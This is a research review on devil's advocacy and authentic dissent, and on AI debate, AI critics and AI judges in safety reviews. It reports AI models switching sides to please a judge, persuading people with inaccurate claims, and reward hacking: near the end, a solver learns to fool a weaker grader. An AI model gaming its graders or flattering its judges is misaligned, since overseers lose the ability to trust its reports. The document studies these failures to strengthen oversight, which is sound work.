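In one experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They chose among eight bands, from "$1 to $75,000" up to more than $525,000. The researchers had picked a case in which people favour a low award, and every participant's position was below $150,000. The researchers had also prepared the messages that appeared to come from the other participants. Each participant read that two others agreed with her. The third, person B, either agreed as well or argued for high compensation.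 When B argued for high compensation, some participants believed this was B's real opinion, and others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere B produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the low award they already favoured, which psychologists call bolstering.

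People have a sensible reason to treat real and role-played dissenters differently, because sincere disagreement is itself evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of safety cases are unsound, and that a careful colleague disagrees with 60% of the unsound ones and 15% of the sound ones. Her disagreement raises the chance that a case is unsound from 20% to 50% (0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.12)), even before she gives her reasons. An appointed advocate attacks every case, so an attack alone leaves the chance at 20%.

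The other experiment, which Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, suggests that something else is going on too. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. The dissenter was the experimenters' accomplice, who typed the same script in four conditions:

- **Authentic dissent:** she believed what she argued, and nobody had asked her to argue it.
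- **Advocate, view unknown:** she played devil's advocate, and the group didn't know her real opinion.
- **Advocate, opposite view:** she played devil's advocate, and the group knew that she really agreed with them.
- **Advocate, same view:** she played devil's advocate, and the group knew that she believed what she was arguing.

Participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Authentic dissent led to more and better solutions than any of the three kinds of devil's advocacy, which did not differ from one another on any measure. In the "same view" condition, the group had the same evidence that the dissenter believed her position as under authentic dissent, but asking her to play the part seems to have cancelled the benefit. Nemeth explains that people respond differently to someone who is acting, because they can't talk her out of her position and she shows no courage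 by taking it.

An assigned critic may persuade herself that the safety case is unsound, but colleagues who remember that the boss appointed her may still listen to her as they would to an advocate.

The script keeps these experiments well controlled, but it also removes one advantage of real dissenters, who may know things that an appointed critic doesn't. Neither experiment posed a question with a right answer, so nobody can say whether the extra thoughts were correct. Bolstering isn't always bad. If an advocate complains that the company's own staff ran the tests, a colleague defending the tests may correctly remember that an outside laboratory ran them.

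### What a group looks for next

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared the effects of real and role-played disagreement in one experiment with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. The researchers asked people individually which alternative they favoured, then put them in groups of three. In some groups all three agreed, while in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups used devil's advocacy and some didn't.

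The researchers measured whether groups searched mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured. A safety team with this bias towards a monitor would ask for more results from its successful tests and leave the incident log from last month's trial unread. Real disagreement reduced one-sided searching more than devil's advocacy did. This was partly because it made groups less confident, and groups that feel sure of their choice see little reason to read the case against it.

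Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), summarising their research on this bias, report that role-played dissent does reduce it, but less than real disagreement does. They also found more bias in groups with a directive leader, and in groups that had to justify a decision that could prove objectively wrong. A safety team that must defend a release to a directive manager meets both conditions.

A devil's advocate may also help a group that already disagrees. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three allocate money between two alternatives, to see whether they would keep backing a losing one. Groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less prone to this. Perhaps the advocate kept the argument going long enough for the group to hear out the real dissenter.

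### Devil's advocates compared with no opposition

Management researchers have judged the devil's advocate more favorably, largely because they have usually compared it with dialectical inquiry, a debate between two opposed plans. At the coding company, a devil's advocate would only attack the plan to use the model on the live product. In dialectical inquiry, a second team would also propose an alternative, such as keeping the model away from the live product for six months, and defend the assumptions behind it.

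Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups using dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy with groups that sought consensus. Both methods led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. The consensus groups, however, were happier with their decisions and keener to work together again. In a later analysis, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found that groups using either method produced better work than their average member did alone, and made better use of members' abilities than consensus groups did.

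Schwenk's meta-analysis of such experiments (1990) found that devil's advocacy worked better than the "expert approach", in which decision-makers receive one recommendation and nobody argues against it. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies spanning fifty years and found that experiments, mostly with students, favour devil's advocacy, while case studies of working managers favour dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad suspects that leadership matters, because the case studies involve managers and the experiments don't. Managers who put effort into arranging a debate may also be inclined to think it worked.

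Direct comparisons don't settle which method is better. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk studied groups that met in person and groups that met by computer. They found that groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose better ones. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make a plan. This reverses the 1986 result on assumptions, but the study had only 25 groups.

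This contradicts Nemeth less than it seems to, because a devil's advocate can be better than no opposition and still worse than a sincere dissenter. Even the bolstering result, as Nemeth describes it, compares people who faced an advocate with people who faced a sincere dissenter, so it doesn't show that an advocate leaves a group more one-sided than no dissent would.

Some evidence also supports Callard's hope that an appointed advocate would bring out facts that few people know. Psychologists study this with the hidden profile task, in which each group member holds some facts that the others lack, and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions on such a task than groups that talked freely. The groups using devil's advocacy also had more personal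 friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues warn that the benefit may shrink when the best option is harder to see from the facts that everyone shares.

### Giving people a preference instead of a role

Sincere dissenters are hard to study because they select themselves. Someone who disagrees with her colleagues may be better informed or more stubborn than they are, and either trait could affect the group. To avoid this problem, Boyle, Hanlon and Russo (2012), in *The Value of Task Conflict to Group Decisions*, led members of four-person groups to favour one or the other of two investments before the groups chose between them.

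No investment was objectively right, so the researchers measured how far people bent new information to support whichever option was ahead. This bias was weakest in groups where the researchers had set up a disagreement, stronger in individuals working alone, and strongest in groups where they had not. Bias was close to zero until a group reached consensus and then rose steadily, so groups that agreed early were the most biased, whether or not the researchers had set up a disagreement.

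When an experimenter installs a preference in someone, she experiences it as her own opinion and her colleagues hear it as one, so her dissent is in effect authentic. Her colleagues also have a reason to engage with her that they lack with an appointed opponent, because they can persuade her to change her mind, while an appointed opponent has to keep her position to do her job.

A company could try something similar without deceiving anyone. It might have half its reviewers start with the incident log and the other half with the 300 successful monitor tests, then ask everyone to write down a provisional verdict before meeting. The reviewers who read the incidents first will probably be more worried. A worry that depends on reading order doesn't show that the safety case is flawed, but it may give the group a real disagreement to resolve. Nobody seems to have tested this method on a safety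 case.

A sincere dissenter doesn't need to be right to be useful. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates, one of whom was the correct choice. Groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate rarely found the right one, but groups whose members disagreed did better, even when every member started with a wrong answer. An engineer worried about the wrong part of the monitor might similarly start a discussion that leads to the real flaw.

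Teaching people about their biases is a poor substitute for disagreement. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, used exercises to show groups how they neglect facts that only one member knows, or favour what they already believe. The trained groups discussed more information and were less biased towards their first preferences, but their decisions were no better. Among untrained groups, those with real disagreement made better decisions. Decision quality was related to how individual members judged the information, not to what the group discussed.

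### Language models as the devil's advocate

Playing devil's advocate can make a person unpopular, which is one reason to give the job to a language model. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They had 120 small groups predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. A separate AI model, RiskComp, gave each group a recommendation. In most groups, a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 then argued against either that recommendation or the majority's view. It either asked a few questions at the start or replied to people throughout the discussion.

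Only the chatbot that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy compared with groups that had no chatbot. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), or very roughly 7 percentage points at most. Since the researchers compared four versions of the chatbot with the control group, one result this strong could easily arise by chance. Chatbots that challenged the majority had no clear effect. People in the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest and their teammates' information as less useful. A company that asks its reviewers whether the advocate helped could therefore be misled.

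Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Their 138 groups of three had to combine private facts to identify the best of three candidates for a faculty job. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged that doing so would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or, if people were agreeing too quickly, play devil's advocate, but it didn't know which candidate was best. Of the 46 groups without GPT-5, 15 (33%) chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) when it wrote to the whole group and the same number when it wrote to each member privately.

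We can't attribute all of the improvement to the devil's advocate, because the researchers didn't test it without the summaries and encouragement. A group also counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and the groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last dissenter to agree, which is nearly the opposite of a devil's advocate's purpose.

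Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help someone who really disagreed. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, they put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". When the model contributed its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another version, the junior could also send the model a private objection, which it rephrased and posted as its own. Juniors took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied.

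Nemeth's results suggest another problem with posting objections this way. It makes authentic dissent look like role-play, so the group doesn't learn that a colleague is worried. Lee and colleagues measured how people experienced the discussion, so we can't tell from their results whether the objections improved anyone's decision.

### Did anyone count correct objections?

Much of the apparent disagreement in this research comes from measuring different things.

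| What researchers measured | Real disagreement | Appointed human advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and solutions | More original and balanced thoughts, and more and better solutions | More defence of the listener's first view than after sincere dissent |
| Information sought | Large reduction in one-sided searching | Smaller reduction |
| Decision quality | More correct choices in hidden profile tasks | Better than consensus or free discussion in several experiments |

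Role-played dissenters look least effective in studies that measure listeners' thoughts and most effective in studies that measure the group's decision. This is partly because the decision studies seldom included a sincere dissenter for comparison. But a role-played dissenter may also improve a decision without changing how anyone thinks. If she mentions a fact that settles the matter, the group can use it while still believing that she was only playing a part.

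None of these researchers counted how many objections were right. Nemeth's team wrote the objections themselves, so the critic's accuracy couldn't vary. The hidden profile experiments have correct answers, but a group can choose the right candidate after several bad arguments, just as a judge can in an AI debate.

Chiang and colleagues came closest, because they knew of a real flaw in RiskComp. They had trained it on data that left out Black defendants with few previous crimes, and its accuracy for such defendants was 48%, compared with 66% overall. At least one chatbot asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants. Others asked about information that nobody had, and some repeated themselves until people ignored them. The researchers didn't count how many comments identified the flaw. None of the chatbots significantly reduced groups' reliance on RiskComp's wrong recommendations,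 so even asking about the real flaw didn't reliably protect people from it.

### When nobody on the team disagrees

A company should first check whether its reviewers actually agree. People often keep doubts to themselves once they know what the majority thinks, so the company should collect written verdicts before the first meeting. If one reviewer puts the chance of a serious failure at 15% and everyone else puts it at 2%, she is a sincere dissenter, even if she would have voted for release. The company can then ask her to explain her estimate without calling her a devil's advocate, which would give others an excuse to discount what she says.

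If everyone does agree, a substantial written attack is probably better than a few minutes of role-play. In Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, that requires such an attack after it decides to buy a stock. Someone spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then answers questions about them. Nemeth considers this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a real dissenter. She gives no figures on whether it improved the firm's investments, but several days of work should at least find more objections than an improvised speech.

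The company can also have an engineer check every specific objection, whether it came from a sincere dissenter, an appointed critic or a chatbot, so that less depends on how the group reacts. The group should vote after the engineer reports back, because the evidence on installed preferences suggests that people start to distort new information once they have agreed.

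## How well do AI debaters argue for answers they do not hold?

If nobody at a company doubts its safety case, the company can ask a language model to argue against the case. The model will usually do so, even if it would have approved the case when asked for a verdict. Its objections may be as good as a real doubter's, or they may be weaker because the model is arguing for an answer it doesn't hold. Researchers usually take the answer a model "holds" to be the one it gives when it isn't assigned a side. Some have trained models to win debates, but most experiments on this question use ordinary chat models told to argue one side.

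### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues' proposal for AI debate depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. One of their examples, about counting prime numbers, shows why this might be true, and the same method would work on a computer log. Suppose a log has a million entries, and a debater claims that the monitor let through 12 dangerous commands when it let through 15. The judge can't read the whole log, but can ask the debater for a separate count for each half. The two counts have to add up to 12, so at least one is wrong. The opponent identifies a wrong count, and the debater then gives separate counts for each half of that section. After about 20 splits, they disagree about a single entry, which the judge can read.

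This works only if the opponent knows where the count goes wrong and one false step is enough to defeat the claim. Many safety arguments combine several weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent could attack overconfidence. But they warn that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, each debater picks an answer, and both may pick the same one, so neither has to lie. In their experiment, however, they told one player to be honest and the other to lie. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and players who are free to choose would learn to be honest. Assigning a liar also matters when the debaters are people, because they might otherwise both tell the truth, and the experiment would not test whether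 an honest debater beats a liar.

The players in that experiment were search programs, and the judge was a small image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When the players took turns choosing pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9% if the liar had named a false digit in advance, and to 74.4% if the liar could switch to another false digit during the game. Lying was therefore harder from a fixed position, and assigning a debater an answer also fixes its position. But a debater can easily make up a test result, while the players in this game had no way to fake a pixel.

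In a later experiment, Michael and colleagues had people debate about a story that the judge hadn't read. Debate helped judges more than consultancy did. Even skilled debaters sometimes misread the story, so their failure to refute a claim didn't prove it true. Kenton and colleagues reported that debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

Khan and colleagues had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their judges, who also couldn't read the story, were 76% accurate, according to *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025). Kenton and colleagues point out that verified quotations helped the judges more on their own than alongside the debaters' arguments, so the debaters may have been more useful for finding evidence than for arguing about it.

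### When a model argues for the answer it would have given

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and the judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. The last column of the table shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly without an assigned side.

| Type of task | Tasks | Judge's disadvantage | Debater's own answer correct |
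|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an article | 3 | Couldn't read the article | 88% |
| Questions on maths, logic, science and general knowledge | 5 | Usually a weaker model | 84% |
| Questions with images | 1 | None (same model as the debaters) | 71% |

When the researchers assigned the answer each AI argued for, judges did better after a debate than after a consultancy in all three types of task. Most judges who couldn't read the article clearly did better with a debate than without help. On the other tasks, debate helped little or not at all, and it sometimes made judges do worse.

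Kenton and colleagues then looked at open debate and open consultancy, in which a model argues for the answer it prefers. They reused the assigned debates instead of running new ones. They asked the model each question directly, then picked out the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's direct answer. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the direct answer.

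With this filtering, the comparison shows how judges respond when a model argues for an answer it would have given anyway. It can't show whether a free choice makes a model argue better, because every debater had the same instructions to argue for a given answer and none knew that it was "choosing" one.

In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were much better at noticing when the model had picked a wrong answer, but slightly less likely to accept a right one.

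Some invented figures illustrate this trade-off. Suppose the model holds the right answer to 84 of 100 questions. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 85% of its answers, right or wrong. In open debate, the judge accepts 75% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. With debate, the judge rejects 6.4 wrong answers instead of 2.4, but also rejects 8.4 more right ones, so overall accuracy falls from 73.8% to 69.4%. Debate would be more accurate only if the model were wrong on more than about 29% of questions. A safety team might still prefer it, because accepting a false claim of safety can do far more harm than rejecting a true one.

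These results hint that models argue better for answers they hold. Judges accepted wrong answers more often in open consultancy, where the consultant held them, than in assigned consultancy. But Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average, which would make the judge more likely to get them wrong too. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

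The results give some support to the premise about lying, since all the debaters were more persuasive when assigned the right answer than the wrong one. But this advantage was clearest on questions without an article, where the judge may already have known the answer. The models' developers had also trained them to be honest, which may have made them unusually poor liars.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this. The other twelve came from a quiz about common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer interpreted it to suit its case.

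A debater can find a real flaw and still lose, so a safety team has good reason to keep the losing side's objections.

### What does a model believe?

A model that argues for a wrong answer isn't lying if it holds that answer, and it may argue for the right answer without holding it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured models' views before the debates began.

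The researchers started with 300 questions that have no official answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Another 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times and had to take a clear side. The researchers counted each model's most common answer to a question as its prior belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145.

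Carro and colleagues admit that this is a fairly weak way of measuring beliefs, and Rennard and colleagues' results show why. Rennard and colleagues asked models to rate their agreement with various statements from −10 to 10, twenty times each, and with different wordings. Two copies of the same model then argued opposite assigned sides before a third copy, which rated the statement again. The smallest Llama model's ratings hardly varied with repetition, and rewording moved them by only 0.3 points on average, but they moved by 8.8 points after a debate. Qwen2-72B's ratings moved by 0.3 points after a debate. So a model can give very consistent answers and still abandon them after reading a few paragraphs of argument.

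Letting a model choose its side doesn't reliably reveal its belief either. Carro and colleagues described a judge whose character conflicted with a model's belief, then asked the model which side it wanted to defend. In one case, the model had put duty above retribution, and the judge was described as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to prefer. When the judge wasn't described, they rarely departed from their earlier answers. A model that knows a safety team wants to release its product might likewise choose to defend the safety case, whatever verdict it would have given a neutral reader.

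For the main experiment, every pair of models debated every question, and each model argued both sides. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates with instructions to be objective. The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale that chess players use. A debater with rating E₁ beats one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

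All four models had higher ratings when arguing for their own view than when arguing against it. A rating lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Models also won more often when arguing for their own view in consultancy, where they had no opponent.

The researchers then asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had made on opposite sides of a question. They didn't tell GPT-5-chat which side the debater favoured. It tended to judge the arguments *against* the debater's own view better on relevance, clarity and use of evidence.

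Models also attacked their opponents more when they argued against their own view, but the difference was small. When GPT-5-chat was asked which of two arguments attacked the opponent less, it picked the one that matched the debater's belief 53.6% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

### Why did the better arguments lose?

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and often leads them to tell longer, more elaborate stories, and that a reader may mistake the added length and detail for quality. They doubt that this explanation applies directly to AI systems, which work very differently from human minds.

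The judge's own opinions may explain more. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, regardless of which models were arguing. The four debaters also seem to have agreed with one another on many of the dilemmas. For example, they consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise. If the judge shared these views, a model that argued for its own view was usually arguing for the judge's view too.

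Suppose all the debaters and the judge favour the same side of every question, and the judge picks that side 85% of the time whatever anyone says. A model will then win 85% of its debates when it argues for its own view and 15% when it argues against it, a gap of about 300 Elo points, even if every model argues equally well on both sides. Having each model argue both sides doesn't remove this gap, because the side the judge favours is always the one the model believes.

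It would also explain why GPT-5-chat disagreed with the verdicts. One question is whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than they have. A debater who defends lying to the client needs a more careful argument than one who opposes it, and will probably lose anyway. The law students in Lind and colleagues' experiment similarly searched harder when the facts were against them.

The debaters' instructions also described a judge with a particular character, but the real judge had none, so some arguments may have suited the described judge better than the real one.

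A better test would use questions on which the debaters disagree. If o3 answers yes to a question and GPT-4o answers no, each could argue for yes and then for no before the same judge. If o3 does relatively better arguing for yes and GPT-4o relatively better arguing for no, belief probably matters, because neither the judge's bias nor one model's greater skill would produce that pattern.

An AI judge of subjective questions could show only what persuades that judge, because without right answers nobody can say which objections were correct. GPT-5-chat's rating for evidence has a similar weakness. It rewarded arguments for using facts and examples, but the researchers didn't check whether these were true, so an invented statistic could have raised an argument's score. The result suggests that a model can write a clear, relevant attack on a safety case it would have approved, but its objections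 could still be shallow.

### How forced positions make debate look better

Suppose a judge believes everything a consultant says. If a coin toss decides which of two answers the consultant defends, the judge will be right 50% of the time. If the consultant instead defends the answer it holds, and that answer is right 84% of the time, the judge will also be right 84% of the time. A debate that brings the judge to 75% is therefore 25 points better than the first consultant but 9 points worse than the second.

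Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal make this criticism of forced positions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their experiments, no model has to defend an answer it rejects. One model proposes a solution to a problem and argues for it. A critic then decides whether it agrees and argues for that verdict. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline is a consultant that argues for its own solution without a critic.

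The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers a computer can check. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A judge that approves every solution gets a poor score, even if most are right.

Adding a critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. One of the judges that did not benefit, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16% to 31% with one, tending instead to summarise the critic's opinion. Five pairs are too few for a general rule, but a company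 could easily run the same check on its own models before relying on them.

A single critique produced nearly all of the gain, and further rounds of argument added nothing. The gain came mainly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions, which matters most in a safety review.

The critic in this experiment was free to approve or reject each solution. When it made mistakes, it mostly approved wrong solutions and seldom invented faults in right ones. A critic assigned to attack would never approve a wrong solution, but it would have to find fault with every correct one. Elasky and colleagues didn't test an assigned attacker on the same problems, so their results can't show which kind of critic finds more real flaws for the time spent checking.

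### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and others, again used assigned positions and questions with right answers. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about 100 pairs of statements on little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would end up saying the same thing in different words, so they told each debater to argue consistently for its assigned statement.

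About half of the human judges started with the right general belief about their topic and half with the wrong one. They picked a statement, read one debate and then picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among judges who questioned a single consultant.

The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but the judges started at 41.3% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, and finished less than 8 points above chance. Combining individual judges' answers by majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident judges raised it to 65.3%.

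The AI judges' results varied by model. The next table gives results for judges with no special instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The result for people, the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B are the only statistically significant ones. The larger AI models probably knew many of the answers already, which left little room to improve. Gemma, a small model, may have done so much worse after hearing both sides because it was too weak to evaluate the arguments. When the researchers gave judges a false belief to start with, debate corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes but made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 even less accurate.

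The same paper reports a result that might count against the premise about lying. Panels of three AI judges discussed a debate after it ended. When all three were copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. This is weak evidence about lying, because the judges were arguing from assigned beliefs and those in the minority mostly gave way to the majority. It is better evidence against using several copies of one model as a review panel.

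AI judges did better in an earlier experiment by Rahman and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Human judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. AI judges were right 69.8% of the time by default and 78.5% with human-like personas, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

People with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2 points from debate on the COVID-19 claims, while sceptics gained only 4.7. Irving and colleagues had worried in 2018 that a judge might cling to a false belief whatever the honest debater said. These results suggest that debate can shift such a judge, but not very far. Rahman and colleagues explain that the judges had no access to the scientific sources, so they had to rely on what the debaters told them. An engineer who can open the test files is much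 better able to check a debater's claims.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, studied persuasion in conversations where, unlike in a debate, no opponent argued the other side. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who voted on which ten British policy positions they expected to argue best and then did about eight hours of paid research. AI models argued for the same ten positions but had no say in choosing them. Members of the public rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a debater or an AI model, and rated it again.

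The human debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI models moved them by another 4.6 points. The models could evidently be persuasive when someone else chose their position, but we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have been more persuasive arguing for positions they held.

Much of the AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while human debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation with those limits and about 37 without them.

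Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Most of the persuasion wore off within five to ten months, but a company may decide whether to release a product within hours of hearing an argument.

The premise about lying assumes that an opponent is there to answer, so this doesn't refute it, but it does show how much depends on that opponent. If a manager chats alone with an AI model instructed to attack a safety case, she may be convinced by objections that an engineer could have refuted in minutes. The company could instead limit the model to its five or ten most serious objections, each with a pointer to the evidence, and let the safety team reply before the manager reads any of them.

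## Do AI critics that are told or trained to object find real errors?

Researchers often have AI critics review computer code or mathematics, because someone can run the code or look up the answer to tell correct objections from merely persuasive ones. Some researchers ask a model to look for faults, while others train it by rewarding successful criticism.

OpenAI researchers built two influential early critics. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticize summaries. The critiques helped people notice flaws they would have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues presented in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), reviewed code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. When McAleese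 and colleagues made it write longer critiques, it caught more real bugs but also invented more. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

### False alarms from AI reviewers

Newer models show the same trade-off. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests whether models that handle text and images notice mistakes in the material users give them. Seven of the models were also given material without mistakes. Models that caught more errors could also raise more false alarms, while cautious models had higher precision.

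*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements. The models often rejected correct programs even with simple prompts, and did so more often with elaborate ones. Among the commercial models, GPT-4o showed this pattern most strongly. Gemini rejected fewer correct programs with the elaborate prompts but accepted more faulty ones. Giving an AI reviewer long, demanding instructions may therefore lead to more false alarms.

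Models may also differ greatly in how often they object to correct work. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) gave several models 15 correct database queries. DeepSeek-R1 70B flagged 7 of them as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 5, o1-preview flagged 1 and o3-mini flagged none. With so few queries, the differences aren't statistically significant, and all these models are now old. But a company could easily run the same test on its own critic by giving it material that engineers have already found sound.

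To save time, the company might check only the objections that the critic calls serious. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviewers from a different model family labelled 70% of their correct findings "major" or "critical", but also 55% of their false alarms. Reviewers that were copies of the model under review gave these labels to 54% of their correct findings and 28% of their false alarms. If a quarter of all objections are real, either label raises the chance of a real flaw to only about 30% when it comes from a different model family, and to about 39% when it comes from a copy.

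Some of those false alarms may be real flaws, because the scoring counted correct reports of defects already in the material as false alarms, and nobody checked the reports by hand. By a rough keyword count, 136 of the 1,995 false alarms from different models were complaints that some feature or tool didn't exist, perhaps because the reviewer's training data didn't include it.

### A critic that gains when the solver fails

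Unlike those reviewers, the critics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) were rewarded for objecting. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model grades another's answers and the grades serve as rewards. The model being trained may learn to get high grades without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues tested whether adding a critic would prevent this.

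Their game has four steps:

1. A solver receives a competition-style maths question and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six votes go to the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.

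A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class acts as both solver and critic, and training improves it in both roles. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed. Neither the solver, the critic nor the judge has access to the correct answers, which the researchers use only to measure results. For comparison, they train one solver with the judge but no critic, and another with the answer key in place of the judge.

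They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts *a* right solutions and *c* wrong ones, and rejects *b* wrong solutions and *d* right ones, the coefficient is

(ab − cd) / √((a + c)(a + d)(b + c)(b + d)).

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. The solver then becomes more persuasive without getting better at maths, and the judge accepts 68 right solutions and 27 wrong ones. The coefficient falls to 0.15, while the solver's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.95.

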